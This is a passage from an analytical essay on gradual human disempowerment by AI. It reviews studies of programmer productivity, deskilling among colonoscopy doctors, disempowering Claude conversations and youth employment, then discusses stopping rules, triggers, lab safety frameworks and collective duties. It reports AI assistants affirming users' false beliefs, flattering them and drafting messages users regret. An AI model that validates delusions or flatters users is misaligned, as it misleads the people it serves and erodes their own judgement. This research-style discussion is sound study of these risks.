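The original trial used tools that are now well out of date, and people who know a project thoroughly may have the least to gain from AI. METR described a follow-up in February 2026. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that METR found a much weaker effect among newly recruited programmers but called this "very weak evidence" because the participants may not have been typical. Programmers who can't imagine working without AI may refuse to join an experiment that takes it away for half of their tasks, and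 the results then leave out the people it helps most. So the follow-up doesn't settle whether AI slows programmers down today. The original trial is still good evidence that people can be wrong about the direction of an effect on their own work, as well as its size.

People can also be right about how AI affects them and miss the problems it causes for others. *Vibe Coding* cites a 2025 survey in which most programmers felt that AI had made them more productive, although automatic records from the company Faros AI showed that their colleagues were taking much longer to review code. By May 2026 Faros had data on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individuals were still producing more, but review times, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. These records don't come from an experiment, so other changes at the same companies may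 have contributed. But a manager who only asked programmers whether AI was helping them could miss the increase in bugs, even if everyone answered honestly.

### Doctors who found fewer growths

The best-known evidence of a lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

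The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. In the three months before the centres installed it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues don't list whether the doctors noticed the decline among their outcomes, but it would have been very hard to notice. Each doctor did about 34 examinations without AI in the second period. At the old rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the new rate in seven or eight. Chance alone often changes such a number by two or three. The researchers told The Hospitalist that even they had expected only a small effect.

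It is much less clear that AI caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may instead have changed their habits.

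Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, worries that the two groups of patients differed. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, other differences may remain. She adds that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect how much they found. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher. This surprised them, but we would expect some of it by chance, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three.

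The loss may also matter less than it appears from the headline figure. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.063 per examination compared with 0.062), and they found eight cancers in the second period and six in the first. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may focus more on exposing the whole bowel and deciding how to handle what they find. They see no harm in this shift as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than give a definite answer.

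A newer study offers some evidence that the effect wears off. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

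| Doctors | Before AI | While using AI | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group found significantly more or fewer polyps at the end than at the start. Six of the 13 doctors did worse, five did better and two stayed the same.

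A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so we know little about them.

Pedersen and colleagues think both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Eye-tracking results from another group fit this explanation. People's eyes travel a shorter distance over the screen when AI is marking growths, so doctors may be getting into the habit of waiting for the marks, which they could break, rather than losing their skill.

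If the Polish result is real, it could also mean that trials overstate the benefit of AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that in some trials the doctors may have been worse without AI because they used it the rest of the time. For example, a doctor might have found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrived, and now find them in 22% without it and 30% with it. A trial would show a gain of eight points, although detection had risen only two points since before AI. Zhou replies that this explanation is hard to support without checking how each trial chose its doctors.

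*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. In contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards, though it compared only six doctors. Outside medicine, Zhou mentions an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote without AI. But we can't infer from brain activity during one essay whether someone will write worse next year.

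### Conversations that people like too much

Doctors and programmers produce results that somebody can count. It is harder to say what a woman has lost when she lets a chatbot decide whether her husband is a narcissist. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of risk:

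- Claude might give a user a false picture of reality, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against him.
- A user might let Claude make her moral judgements.
- A user might let Claude decide or do things that ought to express his own values, such as writing his messages to a partner.

They don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where she wants.

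To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model graded the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe risks were rare. The most common, that the user would form a false picture of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of the total, but in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.

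These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but with only four levels, random guesses would be that close about 63% of the time if every level were equally common. Mistakes also matter more when counting rare cases. If the model wrongly graded just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, which would make the true rate higher.

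Most of these cases are risks rather than losses, because the researchers usually couldn't see what a user valued or what he did next. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against his own values in 0.018%. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". By contrast, most people who had come to believe a conspiracy theory still believed it, and some had ended relationships or lost money over it.

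This is some of the clearest evidence that people can miss a harm while it is happening to them. The researchers also looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude. Users gave more approval than average to conversations with moderate or severe risks, and to those in which they had adopted a false belief. They gave less to conversations in which they had acted against their values, but the researchers often identified those cases by signs of regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. The method is worst at finding harms that nobody notices, because someone who regretted a message a month later and never told Claude wouldn't appear in the figures.

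It also can't show that Claude caused the harm. A man who asks Claude to confirm that his neighbours are spying on him probably suspected them already, and he might have found encouragement on a forum instead. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers that is better evidence of cause. People who talked to a flattering AI model became less willing to repair a conflict with someone, which is a real effect but a much smaller one than a delusion.

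The researchers tracked how the rates changed using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose over the year, most sharply around June, though it stayed below 10%. It rose partly because people talked to Claude more about personal matters, but it also rose within the riskiest subjects. The rise began around the time Anthropic released two new models, but it continued gradually for months, so the researchers don't attribute it to the models alone.

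The rise could even be an illusion. Suppose that in one month users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are risky and 500 are complaints about Claude getting something wrong. If a better model then eliminates 300 of the complaints, the same 20 risky conversations make up 2.9% of the rated conversations instead of 2%. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems.

Anthropic was in effect studying its own product. Two of the four researchers worked there, and Claude models did the grading. The company has an interest in low figures, and outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private. But the findings about user approval are unflattering, and the other two researchers had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they had no obvious reason to play down the problem. The team also published its grading instructions, so other companies could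 run the same study on their own chatbots.

High approval ratings would be more worrying if companies trained AI to earn them. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score possible replies during training, using 360 invented prompts designed to invite Claude to take over. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed how often disempowering answers appeared. Unlike users, the scoring model didn't favor these answers, but it didn't discourage them either.

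### Young workers who can't tell why nobody is hiring

People who can't find a job notice the loss immediately, but they may not know why it happened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy as a whole. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

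The 19% gap compares employment in more and less exposed jobs, so it isn't the share of those young people who lost their jobs. If employment in less exposed jobs grew by 10%, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the exposed ones. Some of the missing workers may also have found other jobs. But the gap has widened steadily, by about half a percentage point a month according to Fortune (2026), and it wouldn't have been visible in national employment figures.

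Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, can also be done from home. Beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Either cause would hurt young workers but not experienced ones, so we can't tell from the age pattern which explanation is right.

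In the first version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tested the remote-work explanation by leaving out occupations that people can do remotely, and the pattern remained. It also remained when they left out technology companies. They found that the losses were concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do the work itself rather than help a person do it, which remote work doesn't obviously explain. Most people who moved to remote work did so in 2020, so the explanation would also have to account for why the gap was still growing in 2026.

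They could answer that poor training takes years to affect hiring. And leaving out remote jobs may remove so many of the most exposed occupations that the rest are no longer typical. The timing is also a problem for the AI explanation. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so any decline that started earlier must have had another cause, perhaps rising interest rates.

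On balance, the evidence suggests that AI is at least part of the cause, but nobody has shown how large a part. All of these studies compare jobs by how much AI could affect them. Brookings, an American policy research organisation, says the research is still in its "first inning". Better evidence would come from comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times, or office jobs that AI can do but people can't do from home (a receptionist's job might be one).

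Even if AI is responsible, it may do the most harm to people other than today's job seekers. A profession that employs a fifth fewer beginners will have plenty of experienced staff for years, so the shortage of people to replace them will become apparent only later.

### Handing over research at an AI company

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring the handover of decisions. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

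Anthropic chose, measured and announced this handover, so it did not go unnoticed. Whether it is a loss depends on what the researchers did with the time they saved. They may have more influence than before if each of them now directs five projects instead of one, but they have less if they approve most of what Claude proposes because they can't keep up. The index would be the same in both cases.

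Claude models also made the ratings. A model might overrate work done by a similar model, or apply the definition of "leading" differently than a person would. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the figure if people rated a random sample of the projects without knowing the model's answers.

The index may have risen so fast partly because of the threshold the company uses to decide that Claude leads a project. Suppose the threshold were 70% of the work. If Claude's share of almost every project rose from 60% to 75%, the index would jump from almost no projects to almost all of them, although people had given up only another 15% of the work. The figure suggests a large change in how Anthropic does research, but the change may have been less sudden than it looks.

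Anthropic's other figures about itself have similar problems. *Vibe Coding* notes that Anthropic's engineers reported large gains from using Claude and finished more code changes a day. The number of code changes measures how much they produce rather than how productive they are. The Decoder likewise described the increase in the company's code output as large but the real gain as unclear. Given the results of METR's trial, relying on the engineers' own impressions would be unwise.

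### From individual losses to a loss of control

No study has shown that a society is losing control of its economy, culture or government to AI. The evidence so far comes mainly from programmers, a few dozen doctors, users of one company's chatbot, young people in certain American jobs, and one company's account of its own research. None of it measures whether people can still change what their institutions do.

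Adding the results together wouldn't provide such a measure. Sharma and colleagues point out that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of harm they looked for. A citizen might get accurate information from Claude, make up her own mind, act on her values, and still find that her vote and her work no longer have much effect. So a complete absence of harmful conversations wouldn't rule out a wider loss of influence, nor would a high rate prove one, since people also made bad decisions about their relationships before chatbots existed.

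The studies also provide little evidence on whether losses reinforce one another. The model in which shared knowledge collapses depends on how much people stop learning when AI gives them good advice, and none of these researchers measured that. In Norway, doctors who gave up AI found about as many polyps as before, which counts against a permanent loss, at least for one skill after a limited period of use. But their hospitals could remove the AI without much trouble. Nobody has tested removing AI from an organisation that had dismissed its experienced staff and rebuilt its work around the technology.

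These studies probably wouldn't have detected a wider loss, so the lack of evidence for one shouldn't reassure us. If people's share of important public decisions were falling by 1% a quarter, as in the slower of the invented series, the colonoscopy records, chatbot ratings and payroll data wouldn't show it. The studies also don't prove that such a loss is under way. Proving that would require evidence that people in many institutions made fewer of the decisions, or could reverse fewer of them, than before AI arrived, and that similar institutions without AI had not changed in the same way.

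## Deciding when to stop, before it is too late

Without proof either way, governments and companies still have to decide how much more work to hand over to AI. Waiting for proof means letting the handovers continue. Knowing when to stop is hard even for one person who has no rivals and knows exactly what each step will do to him.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994, first published in 1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he can turn it up by one setting and collect $10,000, but each increase is permanent. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are agony. He knows this because he may try out all the settings before each choice.

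Every week he has the same good reason to turn the dial, since he will be $10,000 richer and feel no worse. If he turns it every week, after about 19 years he will have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give all the money back to return to 0.

He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences run in a circle, so he can't rank the settings from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) shows how a sensible person might come to have such preferences. Jay can take a fascinating job with low pay, a fairly interesting one with decent pay, or a dull one with very high pay. He prefers the fascinating job to the fairly interesting one, and the fairly interesting one to the dull one, because each time the extra pay seems too small to make up for the duller work.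 But he prefers the dull job to the fascinating one because it pays far more. A planning office that compares each year's arrangements only with the next year's could likewise judge every time that the hours saved outweigh the little control it gives up.

The hammer maker bought robots because his competitors had them, but the self-torturer has no competitors. In *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005), Chrisoula Andreou uses his case to argue that even a fully united and well-informed group can ruin its environment by following understandable preferences, if each step does negligible damage. An agreement to end the race between AI companies or countries might therefore not be enough. A world government with no rivals could still hand over one task at a time to AI until it had handed over too much.

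Luke Elson applies the puzzle to climate policy in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026). If one medium-sized country slightly reduces its flights, the climate will hardly change, but people may lose their jobs when a regional airport closes. Voters can correctly make the same complaint about each policy in turn.

### Choosing a stopping point and keeping to it

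Quinn argues that the man should choose a reasonable setting before he starts and stop when he reaches it. If he chose 300, he will want to go on to 301 when he gets there. But when he made the plan, he already knew he would want this, so it gives him no new reason to change it. White (2015) explains in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that, on Quinn's view, the man should revise a reasonable plan only if he learns something new. The philosopher Michael Bratman appeals to regret. If the man breaks his plan at 300, he has little reason to think he would keep a new plan to stop at 301, so he should expect to continue to the last setting and regret it.

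In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman don't see why the self-torturer would keep turning up the device after passing his planned stopping point. Suppose a woman wearing the device plans to stop at setting 25, but takes one more payment when she gets there and stops at 26. She is richer, can't feel the difference and still has an acceptable life, so it is hard to say what she did wrong.

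Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the self-torturer's aim of a fairly painless life to an author's aim of writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article never endangers the book, but if she always reads one more, she will never finish it. They call this a vague project. She is required to write enough overall and is permitted to write even when she would rather read the paper, but she isn't required to write at any particular moment. She can therefore be irrational over a year without making a single irrational choice. Similarly, the self-torturer must stop somewhere acceptable, and is permitted to stop even when one more turn looks better. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that their argument doesn't extend to most vague projects and doesn't work for the self-torturer either. Part of the dispute is whether the self-torturer's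 case is just the old puzzle about heaps in another form.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac who forgets every earlier turn of the dial. He thinks his pain comes from an accident and has no reason to expect another offer, so he takes the money each time and ends up in agony. We would pity him but not call him irrational. An organisation that compares each year only with the last is in much the same position, although unlike the amnesiac, it could have kept records.

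White points out that Quinn's answer doesn't cover a man who never makes a plan, assumes he will stop in time and ends up at 1,000. He hasn't broken any plan, yet he has clearly gone wrong. White would judge his choices by the plans it would have been reasonable to make at the start, whether or not he made one. A council that bought software without setting any limit on its use can apply this test by asking what limit it would have accepted on the day of purchase, and whether it has already passed that limit.

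A person who intends to stop somewhere acceptable may well do so without a written limit, as people often stop browsing the web in time to finish a memo. A council needs a written limit more, because its members change and new ones may take the current setting as normal.

### Whether the stopping point is arbitrary

Elson argues in his University of Reading article that we should keep to targets such as stopping at 300, even though he accepts that nobody can justify stopping there instead of at 301. He would take £50,000 for an occasional ache in his arm, but thinks £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. People also aim for eight hours of sleep rather than seven hours and 55 minutes, and governments chose 2°C as a limit for global warming partly because it is a round number.

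*Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson, 2024) sets out a stronger defence, based on the standard theory of rational choice. Another $10,000 means less to him as he gets richer, so at some point it no longer justifies the pain of another turn of the dial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each turn adds one unit of pain and the nth payment is worth 100/n units. The 50th payment is then worth two units, the 100th is worth one and the 200th is worth half a unit. He should stop at about 100, but stopping at 90 or 110 would lose him only about a tenth of one per cent of his total benefit. The exact number hardly matters, but it is very important that he stops somewhere near 100, because at 1,000 he would be much worse off than if he had never started.

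This defence doesn't cover every case. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider a smoker for whom each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each cigarette is as worthwhile as any other, so under the standard theory it seems she should smoke either all of them or none. If each handover to AI had a separate 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible failure, a thousand handovers would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Someone who would accept a total risk of 5% would have to stop after about 50, even though the next handover would be no riskier than the first.

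Budolfson worries, more practically, that the self-torturer can't find the best setting in advance. Trying a pain for an hour doesn't tell him what it is like to live with it for years, or what a fortune would be worth to someone in that much pain. The same worry applies to Andreou's more recent proposal that the self-torturer need only make sure he ends up in a good category of settings, because he can't tell where that category begins. Budolfson therefore advises him to keep turning the dial until he can tell he has passed the best setting, and then stop.

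That is good advice if going slightly too far does little harm. Budolfson compares that case to a game in which someone secretly draws a number from 1 to 1,000. Each day the player can stop or continue. If he continues, he wins $10,000 if the drawn number is higher than the number of days he has played, and otherwise he loses $100. He should play until he loses $100. But if he would lose all his winnings instead, he should stop after 500 days to win the most on average, though he will have seen no sign of trouble. Even that plan gives him only an even chance of keeping his money. A society that might pass a point of no return can't safely wait for the first sign that it has gone too far.

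### Why the trigger has to come early

The self-torturer can stop as soon as he decides to, but an institution usually can't. It may have to pass a law, end a contract or train new planners, and it goes on losing control while it does so. The time between deciding to respond and the response taking effect is the lead time. If the loss continues at a steady rate until then, the latest safe moment to decide is when people's share of decisions is at

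trigger = point of no return / (1 − loss per quarter)^(lead time in quarters)

In the invented public body, people's share of decisions starts at 100. Suppose the point of no return is 60, the lead time is eight quarters, and the response then stops the decline completely. At a loss of 3% a quarter, people keep about 78% of their current share over eight quarters, so the body has to decide to respond when the share is about 77. At 6%, they keep only 61%, so it has to decide at about 98, when people have lost almost none of their share. If the body waited until the share reached 60, the share would fall to 47 before the response took effect, even at the slower rate.

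Detecting the decline takes some of the available time. The table compares the last quarter in which the body can safely decide with the quarter in which the cumulative-sum alarm goes off, assuming the readings contain no errors.

| Loss per quarter | Share at which the body must decide | Last safe quarter to decide | Alarm goes off | Time left to find the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 42 | Quarter 10 | 8 years |
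| 3% | 77 | 8 | Quarter 5 | 9 months |
| 6% | 98 | 0 (the start) | Quarter 3 | None |

At 1%, there is plenty of time for a proper trial with a comparison group. At 3%, nine months isn't enough to compare towns that start using the software a year apart. At 6%, the alarm comes three quarters too late, and the share falls to about 51 before the response works, even if everyone agrees to act the day it goes off.

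A shorter lead time helps about as much as a slower loss. If the body could respond in four quarters instead of eight, it could wait until the share had fallen to about 77, even with a loss of 6% a quarter. Much of what makes it possible to stop in time therefore has to be done before any alarm, for example by keeping people who could do the job again.

### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Someone who waits for proof of the cause will often act too late, but someone who acts on every alarm will sometimes stop useful software for nothing, and residents will go back to waiting ten weeks for a reply. A simple way to weigh these mistakes is to act when

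p × H > C

where p is the probability that acting now would prevent a permanent loss, H is how bad that loss would be, and C is the cost of acting. If the loss would be 50 times as bad as the cost of a pause, a pause is worthwhile once p is above 2%. Waiting can still be better if useful evidence will arrive before the last safe quarter. At 1% a quarter it probably will, so an early alarm is a good reason to start a trial and a weak reason to remove the software.

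A more sensitive alarm may not solve the problem. Lowering the limit on the cumulative sum from 25 to 20 would not make the alarm go off in an earlier quarter at either 3% or 6%, and the extra false alarms might lead people to ignore the next one.

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting without proof. In the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The principle fits the 3% and 6% cases, in which certainty about the cause would come too late to be useful.

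The main criticism comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a principle against anything that might cause serious harm forbids every option, because precautions can cause serious harm too. A hospital that turns off its AI may miss cancers, and a town that turns off its planning software may leave families waiting longer for homes. This objection is decisive against such a broad rule. The Rio version is less vulnerable because it covers only serious or irreversible damage and asks for cost-effective measures. But it doesn't specify how likely the damage has to be or how much we should give up to prevent it, so we still have to estimate p, H and C.

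The principle is right that some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A council that wrongly freezes new handovers for a year can resume them later, but it can't go back once it has passed the point of no return. So it makes sense to take a mild, reversible step at the first alarm and wait for better evidence before taking a drastic one. But even a temporary freeze can do permanent harm, because a patient who would have lived with the help of AI may die during it.

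### When nobody knows where the limit is

This arithmetic assumes that the point of no return is at 60, but no one knows where it is for a real institution or a whole society. Suppose an auditor thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80. If she sets her trigger as though it were 60, there is a 50% chance that the true limit is higher and the response will come too late. To cut that chance to 10%, she has to keep the share above 76. With a decline of 3% a quarter and a lead time of eight quarters, this raises the trigger from 77 to 97, which the share reaches after one quarter.

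When harm is gradual, uncertainty about a limit is a reason to act much earlier, as long as passing the limit would be far worse than stopping too soon. People often treat it as a reason to carry on until they know more.

At 6% a quarter, the formula gives a trigger of about 125, which is higher than the share ever was. No trigger can make such a fast handover that safe, because the body would have to respond before the handover began. Watching more closely wouldn't help, but the body could slow the loss to below 3.4% a quarter or shorten its own lead time.

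The trigger can also move. When experienced planners retire, rebuilding the old way of working takes longer. If that raises the lead time from eight quarters to twelve, and people's share of decisions falls 3% a quarter, the trigger rises from 77 to about 86. An office where that share is 80 would have had time to spare under the old trigger but is already late under the new one. The trigger should therefore depend partly on how long it would take to go back, which an office can estimate by regularly doing some of its work without AI.

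### Whether any current rules include such a trigger

Leading AI companies have rules that require extra safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar abilities, as well as harmful manipulation and signs that a model could undermine human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automating AI research.

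These thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. None sets a minimum level for people's influence over the economy, culture or the state. A model far too weak to help anyone build a weapon could rank planning applications in every town in the country without crossing any threshold.

One of OpenAI's thresholds comes closer to what a slow loss of control would require, because it compares something that happens in the world with a fixed baseline. A model can reach the "Critical" level for AI research if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. This threshold measures the speed of research, but a company could use the same method to measure how many of its research decisions people still make.

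The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. That definition doesn't cover the planning office, where people could shut the software down but couldn't do the work without it. Companies must also define their levels of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, though they may add other measures. They must look for further risks to society as well, which could include a loss of human influence, but the code doesn't say how much loss would be too much.

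The International AI Safety Report 2026, which summarises the research for governments, discusses risks to human autonomy. It describes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken people's critical thinking and lead them to trust its answers too readily. This discussion is mainly about how individuals think and choose. The report doesn't recommend policies, so it doesn't propose a level at which anyone should stop.

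Companies have a practical reason to use capability thresholds, because they can test a model before releasing it but can't see how many decisions a town will give it. They can also give very early warning. At 6% a quarter, the public body could act safely only before it had lost anything, and a test on the model is one of the few triggers that could come that early. But the test would have to check whether a model can do ordinary office work well enough that people stop learning to do it, and models may acquire that ability long before they are dangerous in any of the ways companies now test for.

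## Acting when no single step is to blame

An early trigger is useless unless somebody has to act when it goes off. Suppose the planning office's trigger goes off, and a trial shows that the software caused the loss. The supplier delivered what it promised, and the councillors approved every purchase in a public vote. Two planners retired at the usual age. Residents welcomed the quick replies, and the nearest university closed its planning course because hardly anyone applied. All of them contributed to the loss, but it is hard to say that any of them did wrong.

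### Why blame and liability don't fit

In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, the political theorist Elizabeth Kahn (2023) studies outcomes that many people produce without coordinating, and that are worse than the sum of the wrongs attributable to their separate actions. In one of her examples, gentrification, a well-paid newcomer who rents a flat in a cheap neighbourhood wrongs nobody, but when thousands do the same, long-term residents can no longer afford to stay. Nobody is responsible for the whole harm afterwards and, worse, it is unclear whether anybody had a duty to act differently beforehand.

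Courts have sometimes dealt with part of this problem by dividing liability. In cases over the drug diethylstilbestrol, some courts divided it among manufacturers by market share, so plaintiffs didn't have to prove whose drug had injured them. But those plaintiffs had injuries to show. A resident who gets a reply from the town within a day and earns slightly more than last year has no damage to claim for, even if her vote no longer affects what the town builds.

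Liability also tends to depend on carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies should pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees. Liability is especially hard to apply to a slow loss of control, because every company and council involved may have taken reasonable care.

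### A duty to organise

People may still have duties about what happens next. Kahn tests several possible duties on an imagined case in which twenty people release chemical A into a lake, thirty release B and forty release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any mixture of all three gives off a gas that kills six people. Parfit's rule about the smallest group that could have prevented the harm puts the whole duty on the twenty who release A. Kahn objects that this is unfair to them, and that the rule fails if even one of them ignores it. She prefers a rule based on Nefsky's work, under which all ninety people should refrain from releasing their chemicals while the outcome is still open.

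Suppose, for illustration, that each person independently obeys with 95% probability. There is then only a 36% chance that all twenty people with chemical A obey. Asking all ninety people raises the chance of preventing the gas to 56%, because keeping any one of the chemicals out of the lake is enough, but this still fails almost half the time. If a government instead bans A alone and enforces the ban well enough to raise obedience to 99.5%, the ban works about 90% of the time. The government can also make the other seventy people share the cost.

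Kahn therefore thinks that people's main duty is to set up or support bodies that can act for everyone, usually governments. A government can choose one of several workable rules, and people are more willing to make a sacrifice when they expect others to do the same. What the duty requires of each person depends on what others are doing. Someone might begin by finding out who could solve the problem, then join a party, put pressure on a minister or start a new organisation. Once the body exists, she also has to keep watching it. If serious harm is likely before such a body can act, people should hold back in the meantime.

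Kahn discusses several weaknesses of this proposal. Organising may take too long, people who profit from the present arrangement will resist, and governments with the power to prevent great harms have also committed them. She leaves open whether the duty falls on those who contribute to the harm, those who benefit, those most able to help, or everyone.

A slow loss of control to AI is also difficult to act against because people may be losing control of the government they are supposed to use to respond. This could happen if officials depend on AI to draft rules and choose the options. Climate change, by contrast, doesn't make a parliament less able to pass laws about it, at least not directly. If people have a duty to organise against a loss of control, organising is then most useful early, when the evidence is weakest.

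### When the duty begins

In *When to Start Saving the Planet?* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2023), the philosopher Frank Hindriks imagines people who drive gas-guzzling cars for fun, in a case where the harm they cause will decrease only if all of them stop. If a person has a duty to act only when she controls the outcome, hardly anyone will have a duty to prevent such a harm. But if her duty begins only once enough others are ready to join her, everyone can wait for the others to be ready first.

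Hindriks requires only a good enough prospect of success. A person's contribution must significantly raise the chance of preventing the harm, the overall chance of success must be high enough, and she must have good reason to believe that both conditions hold.

Suppose fifty towns share a planning school, which will close unless at least thirty of them each send a trainee. If each of the other 49 towns has a 60% chance of sending one, a town can raise the school's chance of survival from about 49% to about 61% by sending a trainee itself. On Hindriks' view, it probably ought to send someone now, though it can't know whether the school will survive. If each of the others has only a 30% chance of sending one, the school will almost certainly close whatever the town does. The town may have no duty to send a trainee for the school's sake in that case, but it may have a duty to persuade the others.

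Those two duties often overlap, because people rarely listen to someone who doesn't do what she recommends. A council that sends its own trainee first will persuade more towns than one that promises to send a trainee after everybody else has. Hindriks also describes how people create new norms, as happened with smoking. A few people refuse to go along with a practice and openly disapprove of it, and others copy them, partly because they care what people think.

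When the stakes are higher, a smaller chance of success is enough reason to act. Hindriks compares parents who have lost a teddy bear in a shopping mall with parents who have lost their child there. The parents who lost the teddy bear can give up when they are unlikely to find it, but the parents who lost their child should keep looking even if the chance is very small.

Hindriks gives no values for "high enough" or "sufficiently", and says that no general account could, so two councillors can agree about every fact and still disagree about whether their duty has begun. The proposal may also excuse pessimists. If every town thinks the school is doomed and that nobody will listen, none has a duty to do anything, and the school closes. Hindriks accepts this and notes that people who start moral movements often do more than duty requires. Others object that under his account a town must sometimes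 make up for its neighbours' failures, which is unfair. That is a reasonable complaint against the neighbours, but the school will still close if no town makes up for them.

### Requiring people to oversee AI

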